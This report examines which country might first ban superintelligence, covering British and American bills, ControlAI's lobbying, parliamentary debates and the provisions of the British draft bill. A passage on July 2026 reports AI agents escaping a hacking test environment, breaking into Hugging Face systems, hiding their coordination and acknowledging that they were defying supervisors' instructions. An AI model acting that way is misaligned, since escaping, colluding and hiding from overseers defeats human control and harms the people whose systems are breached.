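# Which country could be first to ban superintelligence

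## What a superintelligence ban is and what being first would mean

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), means AI that surpasses humans across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. A ban would be a binding law that forbids anyone to develop it, and no country has one. In September 2026 legislators introduced bills for such a ban in the British Parliament and the United States Congress, but neither has become law. Which country is first depends mostly on politics, but partly on definitions, because people who call for a ban mean different things by "superintelligence" and "ban", and a country could be first in more than one way.

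"Superintelligence" is the loosest of these terms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made it familiar with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but Gizmodo, reporting on the American proposal, still called it "a nebulous term without a clear-cut definition". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, has used two definitions. The context note to its *Statement on Superintelligence* describes AI that can outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while its press release, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most". A system could beat people at most mental work for years while still failing at some of it, so a law that used "most" might apply long before one that used "essentially all". In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's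 *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026), the independent member Lord Tarassenko preferred a five-level scale from the AI company Google DeepMind, which runs from AI that compares with an unskilled person to AI that outperforms everyone.

### Bans, pauses, licences and promises

A ban forbids superintelligence itself. Under ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the draft behind the British proposal, developing such a system would be a crime, and a developer could not offer the hoped-for benefits as a defence. (ControlAI is a non-profit that campaigns for prohibition.)

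A pause halts some AI development until a stated condition is met. In March 2026 U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop the construction of data centres for AI. The moratorium would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law that expressly ended it, according to the bill text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*.

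Licensing lets the work go ahead with official permission. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced a bill to ban superintelligence in September 2026. The bill also includes a licensing rule that would require companies to get federal approval before deploying an advanced system (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

A voluntary commitment is not legally binding. For example, President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule.

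Real proposals combine these. The Sanders and Casar bill contains a permanent ban on superintelligence, a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and a requirement for approval before deployment once the pause ends. If Congress passed only the approval requirement, the United States would have a strict licensing law but no ban. A prohibition with conditions for lifting it, which the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for, is harder to classify. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who signed the statement, said in Hardin's release that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the intent, but a statute along those lines would forbid superintelligence from the day it took effect, and nobody can say when its conditions would be met, so it makes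 sense to count it as a ban.

### How a law can say what it forbids

Legislators have tried three ways of defining what a ban would cover, and the choice affects who would vote for it and who could enforce it.

One way to define superintelligence is by outcome, meaning what the system could do to a state. The British draft covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sobel, the British bill's sponsor, has also backed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers that uses the same type of definition, covering systems that can "escape human oversight". ControlAI, in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, claimed that this could be the first definition of superintelligence in any law. An outcome definition specifies the harm that worries people and excludes ordinary software, but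 a prosecutor would have to show what a system could do to a government, preferably before the harm occurs.

Superintelligence can also be defined by comparison with human ability. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, and added a second part about disempowering humanity. That wording could arguably have covered models already on sale. By the time they introduced the bill, they had narrowed the comparison to AI that exceeds humans across "most domains", according to the release the Orlando Advocate published as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A court would still have to decide which humans and which tasks to use for the comparison.

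The remaining way is to restrict a proxy, something measurable that leads towards superintelligence. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A 2025 Senate bill would have required federal testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, with fines of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Besides computing capacity, the British draft includes other "precursors", among them the ability to hack into systems independently and the automation of AI research. Inspectors can count chips and test for hacking skill in advance, but they cannot test in advance whether a system could subdue a state. However, a proxy is only loosely related to the danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute, so a fixed threshold permits more capable systems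 each year, and a low one also restricts systems that threaten nobody.

### Three ways to be first

The first *bill* is the easiest to settle, with Britain's coming about two weeks before the American one. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 and told the Commons that it was the first in any G7 parliament to aim at banning superintelligence, as the Turkish site Mynet reported in *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, calls it the world's first in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) dates the American bill's introduction to 3 September, five days before Sobel's, but the sponsors only announced it that day. Axios reported at the time, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent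 AI* (2026), that they had not released the full text, and they unveiled the bill on 23 September.

No country has yet passed a law banning superintelligence, and a bill is weak evidence that one will. Sobel's is a private member's bill, which means it was introduced by an MP who is not a minister. Such bills rarely become law and often serve to put pressure on the government, according to *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, an article by lawyers on Mondaq. The lawyers gave 13 November 2026 as the date for its second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principle, and expected it to get little further without government support.

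The first *binding* law is the first ban that applies to a company able to build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It could come years after the first law. A country with no such company could pass a ban in a single session and give up almost nothing, while every laboratory in the world carried on as before. That ban might still be useful as a precedent. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Lord Browne, a former British Defence Secretary, wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence on its own soil and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere. Whether the first law or the first binding one matters more depends on whether the goal is to set a precedent or to stop the work. The first mover could also be an American state, which can pass its own laws unless a federal law overrides them.

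Four tests help to sort the candidates.

- **Political support:** who would vote for a ban, and above all whether the government would, because governments usually control what reaches a final vote.
- **Exposure:** how much the country's economy, companies and tax base depend on the AI development that a ban would stop.
- **Legal route and calendar:** what procedure a ban must go through, and the dates by which it passes or dies.
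- **Capacity to enforce:** whether the authorities could find forbidden work and halt it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, does so only with the developers' consent, as Browne points out.

The tests conflict because low exposure makes a ban easier to pass but less likely to bind anyone who matters.

### How the idea reached legislatures

The demand for a ban began with open letters. One in 2023 asked laboratories to pause training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement that called for a prohibition instead (Bloomberg Government, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree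 that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead.

The list of names drew as much attention as the sentence. It includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, but also Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. A retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff signed, as did a papal adviser on AI, evangelical leaders, a former president of Ireland and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised a statement on extinction risk in 2023, called it the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. The number of signatures later reached 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Signing takes little effort, and the total doesn't show how people would vote if a ban meant giving something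 up. But the letter did give legislators wording they could use. Within two months LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) called for a British law to make the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, and in March 2026 the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted the letter in the draft of his data-centre bill.

Then, in July 2026, an accident gave the argument a concrete example. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents, models that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, got out of the closed test environment and onto the internet. They broke into the working systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios reported that over a thousand agents were involved, and that they tried to hide their coordination while acknowledging to one another that they were breaking their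 supervisors' instructions. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), put the number at 700. Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with its testing partner that had left internet access open, according to lawyers in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Sanders's office gave these incidents as the reason for his bill. They are good evidence that leading companies can lose control of their current systems, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, since none of the models involved was anywhere near able to defeat a government.

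Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, the day Sobel introduced his bill. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the post drew more than 125 million views. He left Anthropic after four months, before any of his shares vested, so he had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate. He also said that he had not seen the company compromise on safety to beat its competitors, and that present models carry no risk of extinction, but he feared what the race would lead to.

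The post was hard to dismiss because Evan Hubinger, who had stayed at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon. Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*.

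Sanders had announced his bill five days before Coxon's warning, and ControlAI had drafted Sobel's long before it, so Coxon inspired neither. He wanted laboratories to coordinate and perhaps temporarily stop improving what models can do, which would be a pause rather than a ban. But his warning did bring supporters into the open. Three days later, by Miotti's account, more than 70 MPs and peers publicly urged Prime Minister Andy Burnham to adopt the British bill. The government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

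### The case for and the case against

Browne and Miotti argue for a ban because nobody knows how to control a system more intelligent than its makers. Browne writes that a nuclear weapon stays under human command, whereas a superintelligence could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. He recalls that before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists calculated the odds of setting the atmosphere alight and found them tiny, while the leading scientists who have studied the risk from superintelligence are telling governments the opposite. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have called for "pacing" AI development, but Miotti replies that a slower route would still lead to an uncontrollable system. Both men want other AI development to continue, so their case assumes that researchers will not solve the control problem along the way and that a law can separate superintelligence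 from similar but useful AI. Hubinger's admission supports the first assumption. The second depends on how the law defines superintelligence, and the British draft would limit work that companies are doing today because it restricts capabilities such as hacking and the automation of AI research.

Opponents argue that a ban would fail, or would stop only the people who obey it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), published three days after the open letter, called the proposal "ultimately futile" and potentially dangerous. The most politically influential form of the argument is about rivals. According to Coxon, the prevailing belief inside Anthropic is that no one else will act responsibly, so the company must build the technology itself, despite the risk. Governments can reason the same way about China, and Trump has resisted sweeping federal oversight of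 AI in any form. A ban could also mean giving up benefits. Bengio, who signed the letter, said in the same press release that AI more capable than most people could help solve major global problems. Miotti concedes part of the argument about rivals. In remarks carried by Mynet, he said that a national law does not deal with the possibility that someone builds superintelligence elsewhere, and that only agreements between countries can. He proposes a coalition of countries that ban it at home and use the West's hold over advanced chips to stop everyone else. If he is right, the first ban protects nobody until other countries follow, including the ones with the laboratories.

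## The British campaign to have lawmakers acknowledge extinction risk

By the time Alex Sobel introduced the British bill, ControlAI had been lobbying lawmakers about superintelligence for almost two years, and more than 125 of them, including Sobel, had signed its public statement on AI. The campaign probably created most of the organised support for a ban in Parliament. But the statement doesn't mention a ban, so the signatures are a poor guide to how many lawmakers would vote for one.

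### Cold emails and short briefings

In late 2024, ControlAI began contacting members of the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It started with no contacts in Parliament. About three of its nine to fifteen staff focused on British lawmakers, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum.

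In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her work as a policy adviser at ControlAI. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, in roughly equal numbers from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures. At first she looked for people with an interest in AI, but that was slow, so she wrote to lawmakers cold and kept writing when they didn't reply. Those who agreed got a 45-minute briefing. She estimates that 80–85% of them knew AI mainly from occasional use of chatbots such as ChatGPT, and few had staff with time to research it.

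She opens by showing lawmakers the 2023 statement on extinction risk and its signatories, who include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She then explains what worries them. If she opened with the claim that AI could cause extinction, lawmakers would expect her to prove it. Some lawmakers suspect the company heads of hyping their products, and she answers that Hinton left Google to speak out and that some employees risked millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This approach gets lawmakers to listen, but it relies heavily on authority. A lawmaker could leave convinced that serious people are worried but have no view on what the law should do about it.

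By May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed. lgonza puts the rate for the whole campaign to May 2026 at 48.5%, excluding lawmakers who supported the cause before the meeting. Lawmakers who accept a briefing on AI risk are probably more open to the argument than those who ignore the email, so neither figure shows how the rest of Parliament would respond.

ControlAI also has a web tool that helps people write to their representatives. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*, counts more than 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers by January 2026. British subscribers to ControlAI's mailing list had sent just over 10,000 emails by May, and lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to them. Nearly all the other signatures came from staff approaching lawmakers directly.

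Little is known about who funds the campaign. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, traces ControlAI to Conjecture, a London AI company, and lists it as a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that can lobby freely and need not publish its donors' names. It also reports that ControlAI was trying to raise £1 million around the start of 2026 and had disclosed no major funders. Particle News' *More than 100 UK lawmakers urge binding controls on frontier AI* names one backer, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded other work on AI risk.

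### Who signed, and what they signed

The campaign passed 100 supporters in the second week of December 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *More Than 100 UK Lawmakers Back Call for Regulations on Advanced AI*). By 5 May 2026 it had 125. Growth may then have slowed, since *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as "more than 125" at the end of July.

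Of the 125, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. The public list in ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* is slightly shorter, with 44 MPs, 44 peers (unelected members of the Lords), 16 members of the Scottish Parliament, nine of the Welsh Senedd and seven of the Northern Ireland Assembly. Of the 44 MPs, 25 stood for Labour in 2024, five for the Scottish National Party, four for the Greens, four for Plaid Cymru (the Welsh nationalists), three for the Conservatives, one for the Liberal Democrats and two for Northern Irish parties. Conservatives are better represented among the peers, who include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. The spread across parties is impressive, but the 25 Labour MPs are a small share of a governing party that won more than 400 seats.

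ControlAI called this the world's first such coalition, which is probably right. lgonza searched the American, European, British and Canadian legislatures, though not exhaustively, and found only one sitting legislator who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the campaign began, U.S. Representative Ted Lieu.

The statement has three short paragraphs. The first says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That is true, so even a lawmaker who thought them wrong could honestly sign that sentence. The second praises specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, and makes the boldest claim: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The third urges Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Labour made that promise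 in its 2024 manifesto, which LabourList quotes as pledging rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Labour MPs could therefore sign without contradicting their party's stated policy.

A signature shows that a lawmaker is willing to be named in public beside the word "extinction", sees superintelligence as a security threat, and wants a law of some kind. Compulsory safety testing or a licensing scheme would satisfy the text as well as a ban would. Some signatories do want a ban, as ControlAI does. Lord Hunt, a former Labour minister, argued for a moratorium in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer and one of the campaign's leading voices, told Ahmed that success for her would be formal recognition of the threat, "guardrails", and serious investment in British AI. That investment would increase Britain's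 exposure and could make a ban harder to pass.

### How it compares with other British campaigns

In the Effective Altruism Forum evaluation, lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and politics. For each, lgonza estimated how many people signed up, how long that took, how many staff worked on it and what advantages it had at the start, such as founders with political connections or celebrity supporters.

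| Campaign | What supporters put their names to | Supporters | Time | Staff working on lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Statement on superintelligence | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | about 3 |
| Zero Hour | Climate and Nature Bill | 246 MPs and peers | 5.5 years | 1–2 |
| People's Pledge | Referendum on EU membership | 87 MPs | 12 months | 3–5 |
| Friends of the Earth, The Big Ask | Motion for a binding climate law | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | 10–20 |
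| Conservative Environment Network | Membership of a caucus | 80, over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Letters against net zero policies | about 50 MPs | 3 years | 0.5–2, informally |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | Pledge on Palestinian rights | 1,152 local councillors | 2 months | 1–3 |
| Results UK | Membership of parliamentary groups | over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 |
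| Greenpeace, Project Climate Vote | Pledge by voters | 223,737 voters | 12 months | unknown |

On these figures, ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year, or 31 per full-time staff member, with none of the others' starting advantages. The verdict was that this is among the fastest and most efficient advocacy campaigns in recent British politics, and that funding it further would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from AI.

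The first half of that verdict depends on which lawmakers are counted. ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge counted only MPs. Counting only MPs, ControlAI recruited about 35 a year, the same as Zero Hour and well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. The efficiency figure is also uncertain, because Zero Hour recruited 45 parliamentarians a year, or between 22 and 45 per member of staff. ControlAI still did well for a small group with an unfamiliar subject, whereas climate campaigners in 2020 were addressing a Parliament that had already adopted a net zero target.

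The evaluation is also not independent. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The post discloses this and acknowledges that some signatories might have reached the same views without a briefing, and that signatures are not policy. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008 and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum, but both campaigns had a large public following as well as signatories in Parliament.

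### What ministers said in the debates

From December 2025 to February 2026, MPs and peers repeatedly questioned ministers about superintelligence, and the answers hardly changed. Ministers said that regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use, that AISI was already testing frontier models, and that they could not speculate about future legislation.

The first debate was on 10 December in Westminster Hall, where MPs debate without voting. ControlAI's staff watched from the public gallery, but Iqbal Mohamed, the independent MP who opened the debate, had prepared with PauseAI, a separate campaign group. According to the official record, republished by Parallel Parliament (2025), four of the signatories on ControlAI's list spoke, and their views differed widely. Only Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru asked for a ban on superintelligence. He said it would have to be global, and urged the government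 to bring the United States and China together at a new safety summit. Of the other three, Anneliese Dodds wanted an AI bill with compulsory testing before release, Sarah Russell spoke mainly about bias against women, and Neil Duncan-Jordan raised a levy on companies that replace workers with AI. Ben Spencer, for the Conservatives, said it was naive at best to expect hostile states to follow international rules on AI. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Lake that Britain was leading discussions at the G7, the OECD and the United Nations, but did not offer a summit.

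In the Lords Grand Committee on 8 January, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative who thanked ControlAI for help with his speech, asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence could cause extinction, prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and champion an international agreement to prohibit it. Lord Leong, answering for the government, agreed to none of these requests, according to Parallel Parliament (2026). He cited £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI under control, and agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that give Britain access to their models. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat signatory, asked whether regulating only the uses of AI gave its developers "a free pass". Leong said that ministers were still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted a single AI bill could cover everything.

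The most direct test came on 29 January, when Hunt, who also thanked ControlAI, asked whether the government would propose an international moratorium. His best argument for moving early was the precedent of the Warnock committee, which in the early 1980s recommended a 14-day limit on research with human embryos, at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only about two days. The rule helped to set a world standard, and Hunt believes its clarity gave British science an advantage. The precedent is encouraging for a country that wants to act first, but Britain could inspect its own embryo laboratories, whereas the main providers of frontier AI are American, as Leong had told peers three weeks earlier.

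In the record on Parallel Parliament (2026), about half of the ten peers who spoke before the minister backed a moratorium or a prohibition. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium was highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not regulate AI under Trump and might obstruct others. Lord Tarassenko, who had consulted colleagues at AISI, thought it would be unenforceable. Lord Markham, a Conservative, argued that superintelligence would be much easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, so a one-sided halt would help North Korea or a terrorist group to build it first. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, never addressed the moratorium by name. She said that becoming a global leader in developing and deploying AI would keep Britain "safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*,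 reasonably took this as a dismissal.

On 3 February, Berger asked a narrower question, about when the government would regulate. Leong replied that some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, and that the government would "legislate where necessary". Viscount Colville, another signatory, asked about a Californian rule that requires developers to publish an assessment of catastrophic risks before releasing a model. Leong answered with figures on investment and skills training (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At that point, Britain was not publicly considering even a transparency law, let alone a ban.

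### Whether the signatures matter

Sceptics can fairly say that signatories risked little and that many of them cannot vote in the Commons. About 46 of the 125 are MPs, or 7% of the Commons. The rest are peers, who can amend and delay bills but can be overruled by the Commons, and members of the devolved legislatures, who have no vote at Westminster. The evaluation rates signing as a fairly high commitment because the subject is technical and controversial, but a Labour backbencher takes little risk in signing a statement that repeats the party's manifesto.

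The campaign sought sponsors for legislation as well as signatures. ControlAI gave the Prime Minister's office a draft bill that parliamentary lawyers had helped to write, and used the web page that lists the signatories to invite lawmakers to introduce it. The first legislative result was the amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which Sobel and a cross-party group proposed to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 18 March 2026. It would let a minister shut down AI systems and data centres when there was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. The minister would also have to report on what might cause such an emergency, including the development of superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment, including two signatories,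 John McDonnell, from the left of Labour, and the Conservative Sir Desmond Swayne. By early May the Commons had not considered it.

The amendment would not ban anything, but six months later Sobel introduced a bill that would. More than 70 MPs and peers urged the government to adopt the bill, nearly as many as the 93 at Westminster who had signed the milder statement. This evidence supports the reply's account of how the bill came about, since the campaign secured a draft, a sponsor and public supporters for a ban. It also supports the sceptics' doubts about the bill's chances, since no minister had moved towards a ban by February. ControlAI briefed the Prime Minister's office, but lgonza found only about one documented meeting between the group and a minister from late 2024 to the end of 2025.

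## The United Kingdom's superintelligence bill and the government's response

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the United Kingdom and would require the government to seek a worldwide ban. He introduced it on 8 September 2026, and the government refused to support it. Twelve weeks later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" on AI but did not propose a ban.

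The fullest text of the bill is ControlAI's draft of May 2026, which has 42 sections. An MP can introduce a bill of this type with little more than a title, and Parliament often prints the text only shortly before the debate, so the official version may differ in places, though probably not by much. *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons on the bill's introduction, gives a definition of superintelligence that matches the draft almost word for word.

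### What the bill would forbid

The test in section 3 is whether a system could seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the authorities. This doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is, so a program that could only hack would qualify if it could put the police out of action and endanger the country. The test excludes any system the authorities could still control, even if it surpassed every living scientist. Most of the bill deals with the precursors to such a system, which sections 4 to 6 divide into resources, skills and accelerants.

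The draft names only one resource, computing capacity, and sets no compute threshold, so companies could buy as much as they liked. The Home Secretary would designate large suppliers, which would have to record who their customers were, how much capacity each one used and for what purpose. Any supplier would have to report customers it suspected of breaking the law.

The draft lists four skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons or armed robots. They count only if the AI can use them without meaningful human direction. The Home Secretary would have to write rules to stop developers from making "material improvements" in these skills. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the skills in training, and manage other abilities that might carry over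 into them. The last requirement could apply broadly, because a model that gets better at programming usually also gets better at finding security flaws.

An accelerant is a research aim that would make superintelligence much more likely. The draft names one, automated AI research and development, and section 14 bans it outright.

Section 7 creates the main offence, which a developer can commit in two ways. One is to work intentionally on superintelligence, or on something designed to bring it closer. The other is to act with "reckless disregard" for a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence, either by ignoring the risk or by going ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. A court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved one of the four skills. It would also treat a relevant breach of the safety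 rules as recklessness unless the developer had evidence to the contrary. So a company could train a general-purpose model, skip a required filter, find that the model was much better at hacking, and be convicted without proof that it wanted to build superintelligence. Section 9 makes it a separate offence to deploy or operate a superintelligent system.

Under the bill, an individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, with a further daily fine if it continued the offence. The court would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and hardware involved, and would normally order their destruction. Automated AI research would carry the same penalties. The Home Secretary would have to set up a scheme for reporting accidents and another to protect whistleblowers.

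Inspectors could enter business premises, demand access to an AI system and test it without the company watching. If one of the four skills was approaching a dangerous level, the Home Secretary could also order a developer to stop work for up to six months, and renew the order, even if the developer had not broken any rule.

Parts of the bill would have to change before a government could accept it. The prohibitions bind the Crown and contain no exemption for the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, so a British agency that trained an AI to hack on its own could be breaking the law. The draft also contains mistakes that would need correcting before it became law, though government lawyers could do this quickly. For instance, the clause that sets the fine for ignoring safety precautions refers to a subsection about reviewing paperwork instead of the one that creates the offence.

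The last part of the bill would require the government to seek a treaty prohibiting superintelligence everywhere, hold or co-host a ministerial meeting in each half of the year, and report annually to Parliament. The government would only have to try to secure the treaty, since no British law can make other states agree. Under section 38, a person would break the ban only if a substantial part of the technical, computing or organisational work took place in the United Kingdom. An executive in California could therefore be guilty of an offence for directing a laboratory in London, but not for running the same project wholly in California.

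### Automated research and Google DeepMind

The ban on automated AI research would affect work that companies are already doing. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Claude wrote 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in the past year as they would previously have improved in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with programming. METR said the estimate was very uncertain, and Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned METR's report and redacted the most useful evidence.

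Anthropic's rules also show that its models work on their successors. *Today's AI safety posts* (Reece, 2026) quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said the company would keep each new frontier model away from research on improving future models for 14 days after training. The model can take part after that. Google seems to be heading towards a similar use of its models. Logan Kilpatrick of Google said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", though the quotation comes second-hand from Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

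The bill would ban only some of this. Section 6 covers AI that acts with "material autonomy", meaning that it shapes the aims, designs or methods of the research without a human specifying or approving them before each important stage. An engineer could legally ask a model to write a particular piece of code, but probably could not leave a group of agents to choose and run experiments over a weekend. The offence also covers work intended to make such research possible, so a company could break the law before its automated researcher worked well.

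In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell ordinary AI development from the dangerous kind. Human approval is a sensible place to draw the line, because a company can record it and an inspector can check the records. But although the draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the four skills, it has no such rule for approvals of research. A laboratory could employ someone to click "approve" before each stage, without understanding much of what the AI proposed, and argue that it had complied.

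Google DeepMind, a London-based company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has the most to lose. In 2025 it announced AlphaEvolve, a system that invents and tests algorithms, and said that the system had sped up part of the training of Gemini, the model that powers it. Section 14 describes this type of work, but whether DeepMind would have broken it depends on how closely people approved each stage. The offences on skills could do the company more damage. Each new version of Gemini is likely to be better at programming, and therefore at hacking, so DeepMind would have to hold back some abilities that its competitors were selling.

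DeepMind could not avoid the bill just by training its models in American data centres, because much of the technical work would still take place in London. If a court held Alphabet responsible for directing that work, the maximum fine would be 10% of its revenue, or about $35 billion based on 2024 revenue of about $350 billion. The obvious way to avoid this would be to move the researchers abroad too. Britain would then have stopped the work within its borders and lost its only frontier developer, but the work would continue elsewhere.

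DeepMind is also the reason a British ban would matter. Because the company is based in London, Britain's law could be the first to restrict a major AI developer from building superintelligence, as well as the first ban to pass.

### The Ten Minute Rule and 13 November

Sobel brought in his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives one backbencher ten minutes to argue for a new law on most Tuesdays and Wednesdays when the Commons sits. An opponent can reply for ten minutes, and MPs then decide whether the bill can be introduced. They often agree without a vote, so a bill's introduction is weak evidence that MPs support it. The speech gives an MP a full chamber and some publicity, and Sobel used his to describe superintelligence as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

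The next stage, second reading, is difficult because private members' bills get theirs only on a limited number of Fridays, and bills from MPs who won places in an annual ballot go first. When time runs out, a clerk reads the titles of the remaining bills, and a single MP can block any of them by calling out "object". Government whips routinely do this to bills that ministers dislike. The sponsor can choose another Friday, but an MP can object again, and the bill fails if it hasn't passed by the end of the parliamentary session.

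The second reading of Sobel's bill was due on Friday 13 November. There is no known account of a debate or vote that day, and a bill in its position would normally have failed for lack of time or because someone objected. Lord Holmes introduced an earlier AI bill in the Lords on 4 March 2025, but UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) lists only a first reading for it.

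Sobel wrote in July that his bill would "compel the government to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", and by that standard it has had some success. On 11 September, a group of MPs and peers wrote to Burnham in support of the bill. Stan reported that they included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. The former Conservative minister Zac Goldsmith and Arlene Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, were also in the group. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to build "a coalition of the willing". Burnham rejected the bill, but he later planned something close to what they wanted at the G20.

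### From a promised AI bill to the Manchester Compact

In 2024 Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models, and for a time it seemed ready to write them. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that companies' voluntary agreements to let the AI Safety Institute (AISI) test their models would become compulsory. He was confident that Trump wouldn't object, according to Transformer's *The AI Security era has begun*. The same week, the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. Transformer saw the new name mainly as an attempt to please Trump, though it expected the institute to focus more on catastrophic risks.

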